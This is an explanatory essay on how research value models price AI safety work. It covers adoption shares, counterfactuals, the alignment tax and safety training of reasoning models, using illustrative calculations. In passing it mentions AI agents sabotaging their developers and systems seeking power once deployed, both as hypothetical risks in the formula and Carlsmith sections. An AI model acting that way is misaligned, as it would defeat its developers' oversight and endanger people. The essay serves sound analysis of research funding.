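# Adoption and the alignment tax in estimates of what AI safety research is worth

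## What a research value model multiplies together

AI safety research develops techniques that make advanced AI systems less likely to do serious harm. A typical technique is a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users, or a monitor that watches an AI agent and stops it when it misbehaves. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, decide whether to use such a technique, and they are often not the people who invented it. If none of them uses it, it does not reduce the risk.

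A research value model estimates the expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe from a piece of research. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Funders want such estimates because they have more proposals than money. In global health they can often use randomised trials, but NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that a trial for existential risk would require several copies of the world, with a different strategy tried in each. A funder can instead trace the path from the work to its effect, estimate the chance of success at each step, and estimate how much good follows if every step succeeds. He acknowledges that this departs from scientific practice and puts numbers on personal beliefs, which may convince nobody else.

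In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify governments spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". A research value model is meant to estimate that effectiveness for individual pieces of research.

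In practice, people use the number mostly for ranking. The Global Priorities Project aimed to advise on the choice between types of work when it made an early proposal for modelling what extra resources in AI safety achieve. According to the proposal's abstract, direct work on safety is preferable if human-level AI is close, while theory and capacity-building are more important if it is far off.

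Many people distrust estimates of what safety research is worth. In 2025, a commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for estimating the cost of saving a life) objected that the estimator has to make up highly uncertain inputs, that readers will disagree about them, and that different inputs give radically different results, but still thought such estimates were underrated. They do seem underrated, if only because a funder who doesn't write down a chance of adoption still acts on one.

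The usual units are the basis point, which is 0.01%, and the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make a basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 of them in expectation.

### The formula

The simplest research value model that gives adoption a place of its own is a product:

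fall in risk = R × s × e × a × c

- R, the baseline risk, is the probability of catastrophe from the particular failure that the technique addresses, in a world without the technique.
- s, technical success, is the probability that the research yields a technique that works on the systems that matter, in time.
- e, effectiveness, is the share of the relevant risk that the technique removes at a developer that uses it properly.
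- a, adoption, is the share of the risk, weighted by developer, that comes from systems on which developers actually use the technique.
- c, the counterfactual share, is the part of the benefit that would not have come about without this research.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* gives a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years, and notes that experts commonly name 10%, 20% or even 50% for the next few decades. Those figures cover every way AI might end humanity, so R for a single technique is smaller. A monitor that catches an AI agent sabotaging its developer does little about a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, so the monitor's R includes only the risk from sabotage. Changing R scales the estimated value of all projects aimed at the same failure by the same factor, so it cannot change their ranking.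 R matters when a funder compares work on different failures, or work on AI with work on pandemics.

Technical success, s, is the chance that the research works, and effectiveness, e, is how much it helps if it does. A tool might have a 30% chance of ever working on frontier models and, if it works, catch half of the dangerous cases (illustrative numbers). Some models use a single quantity for both, such as the productivity of safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast to develop AI. The true productivity is unknown, but at the value fitted to one group's forecasts, a month of research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of every later hazard, where hazard is the rate at which risk builds up.

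A low counterfactual share can reduce an otherwise large estimate to almost nothing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives the harshest version of this argument, claiming that AI companies fund safety work until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work with a commercial payoff would therefore have happened anyway, and its counterfactual impact is roughly zero. The paper allows that someone who cares about safety may do the work better than commerce requires, and that a company may be slow to see what would be profitable. But if the argument is even half right, a and c tend to move in opposite directions, because the techniques that companies most want to adopt are the ones they would have developed themselves.

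One way to estimate a counterfactual is to forecast the same event with and without the funding. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the company that makes the forecasting tool, does this for 18 funding proposals in AI safety. The AI forecaster estimated how likely outside actors were, by the end of 2028, to take a documented action that required substantial resources and relied on each project's new work. For Transluce, which makes tools for evaluating AI models, the forecast that two frontier laboratories or government safety institutes would document using its tools in official evaluations rose from 21% with no grant to 31% with the full one. For Timaeus, another research organisation, the forecast that two unaffiliated safety groups would use or extend its methods rose from 46% to 49%.

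Timaeus has the higher expected uptake, but the grant makes a bigger difference to Transluce's. Transluce asked for more than three times as much money, so the gains per dollar are about equal. These figures are a program's guesses about two different events, and use by two laboratories doesn't show what share of the world's risk the research would remove. The most useful part to copy is the comparison of expected uptake with and without the grant.

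### A worked example

An illustrative research programme has R = 10%, s = 0.3, e = 0.5, a = 0.2 and c = 0.5. If the research succeeds, the technique removes half of the risk wherever developers use it, and they use it on systems that carry a fifth of the risk. The probability of catastrophe then falls by 10% × 0.5 × 0.2, which is 1 percentage point. Half of that fall would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.5 points. The research has a 30% chance of succeeding, so the expected fall is 0.15 percentage points, or 1,500 microdooms.

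A funder might convert that figure into dollars using a price per basis point of risk reduction. NunoSempere suggests that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million. His estimate assumes that the existential risk community spends all its money and brings the risk down to zero. At that price, the programme's 15 basis points are worth up to $81 million. If a were 0.02 instead of 0.2, that value would fall to $8.1 million, even though the technique would be just as good.

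Tripling adoption from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the expected fall in risk to 0.45 percentage points, or 4,500 microdooms. Leaving adoption at 0.2 and tripling technical success from 0.3 to 0.9 gives the same result, because the model multiplies the two factors. A funder who can afford only one more project therefore has to ask which is easier to raise, the chance that the technique works or the share of the risk to which developers apply it. Arithmetic can't settle that question, because the answer depends on developers, markets and laws.

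The factors multiply because every one of them has to hold. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* applies the same reasoning to Google's safety plan of April 2025 and counts eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. If the eight were independent and each 80% likely (again an illustrative number), the chance that all of them hold would be about 17%. The essay argues for plans with alternatives, where any one of several conditions is enough. Two independent lines of research with s = 0.3 each would give a 51% chance that at least one works. Alternatives help less with adoption, because a developer that rejects one technique over its alignment tax may well reject the other for the same reason.

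Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Suppose the programme has two equally likely outcomes. In one, the technique removes 90% of the risk and a reaches 0.4; in the other, it removes 10% and nobody uses it. The averages are e = 0.5 and a = 0.2, as in the example, but the true average of e × a is 0.18 rather than 0.10, so the programme is worth 2,700 microdooms. If the pairing is reversed, so that the strong version is too expensive for anyone to use and the weak version reaches a = 0.4, the averages stay the same but the value drops to 300 microdooms. These numbers are illustrative, but the reversed case is plausible because stronger protection often costs more.

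The simple product also makes a smaller error when R is high, overstating how much research lowers the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety and other research. It adds up hazard over time into a total H and sets the probability of catastrophe at 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, not effectiveness. Its reference scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe, or H = log 4. Halving the hazard there lowers the probability to 50%, a fall of 25 points. The simple product, with effectiveness at 0.5 and every other share at 1, would give a fall of 37.5 points. At R = 10% the difference hardly matters, since the two methods give 4.9 and 5 points.

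### Adoption as a share of the risk

The value of research depends on adoption in other fields too. ALLFED is a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. NunoSempere finds its research hard to value because its effect in a crisis depends on someone hearing the advice and someone else acting on it. Adoption is more complicated in AI because several developers build dangerous systems at once, and some may adopt the research while others don't.

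The adoption term, a, is the share of the risk that comes from systems the technique is used on. A yes-or-no answer isn't useful when some developers use the technique and others don't, and counting developers is not much better, because some account for far more of the risk than others. Suppose there are five frontier developers. Four are careful, and each accounts for 5% of the risk from the failure in question. The fifth is reckless and accounts for the remaining 80%. If the four careful developers use the technique on everything they build and the fifth doesn't use it, 80% of developers have adopted it, but a is 0.2.

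The formula is a = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ is developer i's share of the risk and uᵢ is the fraction of that developer's risk that comes from systems on which it actually uses the technique. If the reckless developer in the illustration applies the technique to systems that carry a quarter of its risk, perhaps its public products but not the models it runs internally, that adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to a, as much as the other four developers contribute together.

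There is some reason to expect adoption to be lopsided in this way. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity) argues that, without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious laboratories will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones, and that the reckless ones are more likely to kill everyone. The essay combines these premises with assumptions about how fast each kind of laboratory advances to reach a much stronger conclusion. It doesn't measure any of them, but the first two are plausible without the rest, since whatever makes a company careless about danger probably also makes it reluctant to spend on safety. If they are true, a simple count of adopters will usually overstate a technique's value.

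Adoption also has to come before the developer deploys the dangerous system, including for use inside the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, and the safety knowledge in its equations lowers only future hazard. Suppose risk builds up evenly over 24 months and every developer adopts the technique at month 12. Adoption is universal by the end, but a is about 0.5 because half of the risk came from systems that ran without the technique. If developers had waited until month 18, a would be 0.25. The loss belongs in s when researchers finish too late, and in a when they finish in time but developers are slow to adopt the technique. A modeller who enters the same delay in both counts it twice.

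A developer may leave a working technique unused because of its alignment tax (also called safety tax), the performance lost or the extra money or time spent in making a system safe. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* models developers as having only a limited willingness or ability to give up usefulness for safety. According to the topic page *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Researchers can lower it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align, or others can get companies and governments to accept it.

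## How published estimates handle adoption

Most published estimates of what AI safety research is worth have no separate factor for adoption. They either include it in a single guess about how much risk the research removes, or cover only the steps before anyone decides whether to use the results. Economists who value farm and medical research faced the same problem earlier and added adoption to their formulas.

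### Farm research and medical research

The agricultural economists Julian Alston, George Norton and Philip Pardey set out the standard method for farm research in *Science under Scarcity* (1995). They estimate how far a new crop variety or farming method lowers the cost of production across a whole industry. In simplified form:

fall in cost in year t = k × p × Aₜ × (1 − δₜ)

Here k is the saving on farms that use the new method, p is the probability that the research succeeds, Aₜ is the share of production from farms using the method in year t, and δₜ is the part of the gain that has worn off by then, for example because pests have adapted to a resistant variety. Setting δₜ aside, k, p and Aₜ correspond to effectiveness, technical success and adoption in the formula for AI research.

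The analyst also has to choose a path for A. Normally there is a lag before the first farmers switch, and then adoption climbs to a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that uptake starts two years after release and rises steadily over the next eight years to a ceiling of 60%. Average adoption is 42% over the first twenty years but only 10% over the first six. Twenty years is a sensible period for wheat, because farmers who switch late still gain at every later harvest. If the danger from AI built up evenly over six years, the same curve would give a = 0.10.

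A health service can recommend a drug that doctors then don't prescribe. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, worked on cases from NICE, the body that advises the UK's health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE cannot make anyone follow its guidance. The framework has four states of the world, because knowledge about a treatment and use of it can each be either current or perfect. Perfect use means every eligible patient gets the treatment if it is worth the money, and nobody gets it otherwise.

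One of their cases is orlistat, a drug for obesity, which about half of the eligible patients were taking. The net benefit per patient, with a year of healthy life valued at £30,000, was:

| | Current knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | £82 | £82 |
| Perfect use | £163 | £187 |

With perfect use, better knowledge adds £24 per patient, or about £2 million over the whole eligible population. Even without new knowledge, getting the drug to everyone who should have it adds £81 per patient, or £6.8 million, more than three times as much. In the top row, where use stays as it is, better knowledge adds nothing, because Fenwick and colleagues begin by assuming that new findings don't change what doctors do. They call the difference along that row the "realizable" value of research. All of these figures are upper limits because they leave out the cost of a trial or of a campaign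 to persuade doctors.

The assumption behind the top row is harsh, and a later test relaxes it. Evidence sometimes changes practice. One study of drugs to prevent blood clots after hip replacements put uptake at 50% with current knowledge and 64% with perfect knowledge, so the value of research there would also include the benefit to the additional patients. *Assessing the expected value of research* (Grimm et al.) reports that the methods used in practice leave this effect out. The effect probably exists in AI too. A company that doubts a monitoring technique may start using it after a convincing test, in which case the same experiment raises both the estimate of e and the real value of a.

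Grimm, Dixon and Stevens, in *Are we over-estimating the value of further research?*, reviewed 29 studies that put a population-wide value on medical research and found that 27 still implicitly assumed 100% uptake, meaning that everyone would use whatever the research recommended. The two exceptions were the hip replacement study and a study of a breast cancer drug, which assumed 67% uptake. Both held uptake constant over time. The reviewers accept that assuming full uptake is a legitimate way to estimate an upper bound, but they warn that the resulting figure can badly mislead a funder when full uptake is unachievable.

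In *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020) later separated the losses from slow, low and delayed uptake, which correspond to the climb, the ceiling and the lag in the farm model. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer that will adopt a technique next year may only need better documentation, while one that will never adopt it voluntarily may have to be required to by law. The basic framework is still in use. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a 2024 review, counts 16 studies that use it, more than for any other approach, and *Expected value of implementation of icosapent ethyl in Sweden* (2025) applies it to a heart drug.

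### From researchers straight to risk

The Global Priorities Project's proposed model for AI safety is described in an abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The model would include a joint probability distribution over when human-level AI arrives and what work would help in each scenario, with diminishing returns to extra work. The abstract doesn't mention whether developers would use the results. Related work by the same circle of researchers has a similar gap. The institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a model by his colleague Max Dalton that tracks how money and people turn into "useful progress or solutions", which makes it a model of s in the terms used here.

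*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for working early, and on risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will join later. The Global Priorities Project turned its method into a web tool for estimating the chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe. The user enters the total risk, the eventual size of the safety community, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert. With a risk of 10%, a community of 2,000 and a share of 20% (illustrative numbers), the estimate is roughly 0.1 × 0.2 / 2,000, or 10 microdooms. The 20% includes an implicit assumption about adoption. A user who assumes every company will apply the extra research will enter a higher share than one who assumes half of them will ignore it, but the tool doesn't prompt users to consider this.

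The microdoom estimates convert numbers of people into reductions in risk in much the same way. The best-known figure is 49 microdooms for one more career. It is based on the assumptions that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. A linear alternative, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points, gives 10 microdooms per career. Another estimate attributes a 10-point reduction to the existing 350 people, with nine-tenths of it due to the best tenth of them. That gives an average of 286 microdooms per person but only 31 for the median person. These figures differ by a factor of nearly thirty, and none of them accounts for adoption.

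Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) gives the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work matters, then divides by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this credits a newcomer with the average researcher's impact, although the chance of success with 500 people is surely much more than half the chance with 1,000. They suggested instead that each doubling of cumulative effort might lower the risk by 5–10% of its current level. Another commenter came closer to the issue of adoption, noting that it may not be feasible to solve alignment "in a competitive way without strong coordination". Neither the original calculation nor the suggested correction estimates how likely that is.

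The 5% then became the default in a career calculator published in 2026. Its author has since disowned some of the other inputs, so the results are of little use, but the structure is typical. The calculator multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the fall per doubling, the newcomer's share of all research, and the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, which is a counterfactual share, c. It does not include a factor for adoption, a.

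The author says that nobody has measured the fall in risk per doubling of research, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge it without splitting it up. For illustration, if a doubling removed 25% of the risk wherever developers used the results, and a were 0.2, the overall fall would be 5%. It would also be 5% if the doubling removed 6.25% and a were 0.8. The calculator gives the same answer in both cases, although someone who holds the first view should look for ways to get existing techniques into use, and someone who holds the second should look for better techniques.

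Another model, which compares general alignment research with research on making advanced AI good for animals, goes further than the others and in effect sets a to 1. It counts alignment as solved if total spending exceeds an unknown cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and the estimated chance of this is 12%. Once alignment is solved, the developers of superintelligent AI can direct it at any goal they choose. The model doesn't include the possibility that a developer has access to the solution but declines to adopt it.

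### Counting research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models of its own programmes that estimate quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of risk. Each year of work is weighted by the researcher's type and ability and by the topic's relevance, which is measured against research on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with hostile inputs). Work done a year later counts for 20% less. The modellers reasonably stopped at research years because converting them into basis points of risk takes strong assumptions, while it is easier to find out how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study.

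The omission matters more when programmes have similar estimates. In the models, a competition to detect hidden backdoors in AI systems is estimated to produce 390 QARYs per million dollars, and stipends for undergraduates 340. The ranking would flip if the research from the stipends had 15% more adoption. A social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is estimated to produce 29,000 per million dollars, and a programme called Atlas 4.7. Adoption would have to differ by a factor of about 6,000 to reverse that ranking.

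A bigger problem is that the QARY does not count work that raises adoption. The modellers acknowledge that the framework puts no value on the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A lobbyist who doubled the use of every existing safety technique would score zero. Within research, the relevance weight could partly account for adoption, but the analyst would have to estimate adoption first. For example, an analyst could give a topic a third of the weight if developers are a third as likely to use its results.

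### Probabilities of no effect and of harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has been developing the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool for comparing very different kinds of charitable projects. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) explains how the organisation's researchers approach existential risk. They estimate the chance that a project has any effect on the risk, then the chance that the effect is good rather than bad, and then the size of the effect. In an example by her colleague Laura Duffy, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance of that effect being good.

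The tool improves on most career estimates because it allows for research that does nothing and research that raises the risk. For a large project against misaligned AI, costing more than $8 billion, its default was a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The expected benefit is therefore 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of the benefit of certain success.

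A project can have no effect because the technique fails, because nobody uses it, or because someone else would have produced it anyway. The 97.3% covers all three. If the technique had a 30% chance of working and use were the only other obstacle, the remaining 2.7% would imply a 9% chance that developers use a working technique. If it had a 3% chance of working, the implied chance of use would be 90%. On a forum, one critic thought a 3% chance of success was far too low for $8 billion, and the reply was that the team doubted that money alone could solve problems. Separate estimates for technical success and use would at least let the two sides find out which one they disagree about.

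That 9% is the chance of any use, which captures only part of *a*. The size of the effect captures another part, since adoption by one careful company would count as an effect, but a small one. How long the effect lasts captures a further part, and Clatterbuck reports that this duration very strongly influences the results. Her example is a measure that Congress overturns after five years. A company that drops a monitor from its next generation of models would reduce *a* in a similar way.

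### Risk models with a deployment step

Estimates of R sometimes treat developers' decisions more carefully than estimates of research value do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. His third premise, to which he assigns 40%, is that safe advanced systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. This premise combines a large alignment tax with developers' temptation to deploy unsafe systems instead.

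A funder could use the third premise to value research that makes safe systems easier to build. If a research programme lowered that premise's probability from 40% to an illustrative 30% and left the others alone, Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. This calculation has no separate s or a, but it does tie the value of the research to what developers will want to deploy.

The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will go on to seek power in harmful ways. A single company's systems could make it true, so the premise may be nearly as likely as before even if most developers use a safe design.

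The broader Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk as a network of linked questions, including when developers end up deploying a misaligned system, and implements the network in software that accepts probabilities. Unlike a product, a network can represent dependence between factors, for instance that safe designs are more likely to be used if the alignment tax is low. Borrowing numbers from it requires care because, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out, arguments about AI risk often rest on incompatible conceptual frameworks. For example, modellers may differ on whether their probability of deployment already assumes that regulators are watching.

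### Making adoption explicit in the microdoom estimate

The figure of 49 microdooms is a good one to take apart because its assumptions are so few. It matches a curve on which a workforce of n people lowers the risk by

20 points × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

With 350 people in the field, the fall so far is 10.2 points. One more person adds 0.0049 points, which is 49 microdooms.

The full workforce of 100,000 is estimated to lower the risk by 20 points. Since this is the work of the whole field, c is 1 in the formula from the previous section, and R × s × e × a must equal 0.2. The microdoom estimates assume only that R, the risk from AI, is above 20%. If R is 50%, and a workforce this large has an 80% chance of finding techniques that remove 80% of the risk where developers use them, then a must be 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.63. If R is 25%, a would have to be 1.25, which is impossible.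 At that level of risk, a would have to be 0.8 even if the research were certain to succeed and removed all the risk wherever developers used it. These values of R, s and e are illustrative, but for anyone whose R is not far above 20%, the estimate requires nearly universal adoption.

Someone who thinks a is closer to 0.2 could multiply the 49 microdooms by 0.2/0.63, which gives about 16. This assumes the original 20 points already allowed for incomplete adoption. If the 20 points were instead based on everyone using the research, the right correction is to multiply the 49 microdooms by 0.2, which gives about 10. It is unclear from the published estimate which reading is correct, and the same ambiguity affects every model that leaves adoption out.

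Low adoption also changes the shape of the curve. With R = 50% and a = 0.2, even perfect research can't lower the risk by more than 10 percentage points. On the published curve, the 350 people already in the field account for a slightly larger reduction. Taken literally, this means another researcher would be worth nothing unless adoption rose. The curve isn't precise enough to support that conclusion about a real career, but a logarithmic curve without a ceiling is the wrong shape when developers responsible for most of the risk won't use the results.

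### Newer estimates

The newest estimates only partly account for adoption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has no separate term for it. The paper implicitly assumes either that every developer uses the results at once, or that the fitted productivity of research already reflects their failure to do so. The AI forecasts for 18 funding proposals come closest to an adoption term, but they don't connect use of the research to a share of the risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives different risk figures for different levels of political will, which varies adoption indirectly. Rethink Priorities has a model that evaluates whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support, so any allowance for adoption has to be made in the estimate for each project.

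The table lists the main models by where adoption enters.

| Model | What it estimates | Where adoption sits |
|---|---|---|
| Alston, Norton and Pardey | Fall in farm production costs | Its own factor, with a lag and a ceiling |
| Fenwick and colleagues | Value of medical research and of wider use | Its own factor, valued separately from research |
| Global Priorities Project's proposal | Value of extra resources for AI safety | Absent from the published abstract |
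| Global Priorities Project's web tool | Chance that one more researcher averts catastrophe | Folded into the share of bad outcomes averted |
| Microdoom estimates | Fall in risk from one more career | Folded into the total fall in risk |
| *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* | Value of one more career | Folded into the chance of averting disaster |
| Career calculator of 2026 | Value of one more career | Folded into the fall in risk per doubling of research |
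| Center for AI Safety's QARYs | Research years gained per dollar | Absent, since the model stops at research |
| Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model | Value of a project, including possible harm | Folded into the chance, size and duration of any effect |
| Carlsmith | Probability of catastrophe | Partly explicit, as the appeal of deploying unsafe systems |
| MTAIR | Links between disputed questions about AI risk | Partly explicit, in questions about deployment |
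| Forecasts for 18 funding proposals | Documented use with and without a grant | Explicit, but with no link to a share of risk |

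## What the alignment tax consists of and how it is measured

Whether a developer uses a safety technique depends partly on its alignment tax, which is what the developer gives up by using it. People report the tax in benchmark points, percentages of computing power, dollars or months, and a technique with almost no tax in one of these units can have a very large one in another.

### Performance, development and time

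In 2022 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, distinguished three alignment taxes:

- A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with the same model left unaligned.
- A development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate its answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

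Researchers usually measure the performance tax in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into money. Leike suggested measuring how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to get back to its old score. If a model can match its old score only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the extra cost is 3 × 10%, or 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that counts all four answers, and the unaligned model also has to produce one.)

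A company pays the performance tax on every use, so its total cost grows with sales, and a rival that skips the technique can undercut it. The development tax is closer to a fixed cost. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. He thought most of that expense didn't depend on the size of the model. For illustration, $10 million of alignment work would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million model and 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, so this tax weighs most heavily on small developers.

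Delay can hurt even a rich company, because a rival may release a better model in the meantime. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. He doubted that this would continue, since more capable models would eventually need techniques that were still in development.

He also noted that the performance tax matters much less for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, because they don't compete for customers. A technique that makes a chatbot too slow to sell might still be practical for those internal systems. For adoption estimates, this means the same technique can impose different taxes on a developer's public and internal systems, which may account for very different shares of the developer's risk.

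### How the tax changes with capability

The tax also changes as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats it as a function of a technology's capability. For each level of capability, the function gives the safety investment needed to avert the danger, as a share of capability investment.

Some problems need solving only once. Engineers can protect a noisy signal with error-correcting codes, and after that the protection adds very little overhead. Computer security needs ongoing work, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in. Most problems are a mixture of the two kinds. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency slightly, and many individual security holes can be fixed for good.

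Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, then peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe, and finally settle at the cost of whatever protection remains necessary. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers manage to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax settles. Developers should find it relatively easy to coordinate if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but they would need "very serious coordination" if safety ever required a thousand times as much investment as capability.

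An average alignment tax can hide years in which the tax is higher than a developer will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends the same amount on capability every year for ten years and will accept a tax of up to 20%. If safety requires 10% every year, the developer stays safe throughout. If it requires 2% in nine of the years and 82% in the other, the average is still 10%, but the developer runs a system without enough protection for one year. One such year may be enough for an irreversible catastrophe.

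A sudden peak in the alignment tax is harder to meet because almost all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after a large jump in capability. Developers may tolerate a short peak more readily than a long one, since they can treat it as a one-off.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the AI safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and that by the time systems are strongly superintelligent, researchers will probably have worked out much of the theory of supervising them. Between those stages, AI may automate capabilities research faster than safety research, because capabilities are easier to score, and that would raise the tax. Automating safety research faster would lower it. He says he isn't very confident in this picture.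 If it is right, the measurements below probably come from before the peak, and a small tax on a present-day chatbot is weak evidence of how high the peak will be.

### Lost reasoning ability

Askell and colleagues were already writing about an alignment tax on language models in 2021. The early measurements came from training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI found that InstructGPT did slightly worse after this training on some tests of question answering and translation, and that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the process recovered most of the loss. Lin and colleagues (2024) made the first comprehensive study. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they found losses in translation, reading comprehension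 and question answering, and that merging models, the best remedy they tried, reduced the loss but did not quite remove it.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. They then tested the model on three mathematics and science benchmarks and on 1,000 harmful questions.

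| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning performance by 7 points, and the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the science benchmark score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all. The training runs on s1.1-32B took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the alignment tax was what Leike calls a performance tax.

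The result contradicts the study that introduced SafeChain, which reported improvements on some reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also used a simple method, training on safety examples alone, whereas DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a final stage that works on harmlessness and reasoning together. Their numbers are better read as the loss in reasoning ability from crude safety training than as the smallest loss achievable.

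The loss may occur because safety examples written by another model clash with the way the trained model normally reasons. Huang and colleagues found a hint of this when a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point of reasoning accuracy after training on SafeChain, whose examples also came from a DeepSeek model, though its harmful answers fell less too. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the explanation directly by rewriting safety examples to fit the model about to be trained. Compared with training on the original examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better for DirectRefusal and 21.2% better for another dataset, and safety held up. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from its own style.

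Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Their method tries to prevent the drop during training. At each step it calculates g_s, the change to the model that would most improve safety, and g_r, the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, the method replaces g_s with

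g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. For small enough steps, the remaining change does not harm reasoning on the training tasks.

In the developers' own tests of their new method on a model with 7 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks was 65.5 before safety training, 61.5 after an older method called STAR-1, and 64.8 after the new one. The averages for a smaller and a larger model rose slightly. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, which is nearly true of the averages. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one of the two coding benchmarks, and small gains on three other benchmarks offset less than half of that. A company that sells a coding assistant would care about those 6 points. Small differences are also hard to interpret, since one of the benchmarks, AIME,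 has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves its score by more than 3 points.

### Whether the tax can disappear

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric theory of how low the tax can go. A language model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Alignment training can shift the representation by a limited distance, B. If α is the angle between safety and a single capability, the largest safety gain, ΔS, that is compatible with a change in capability of ΔC is

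ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

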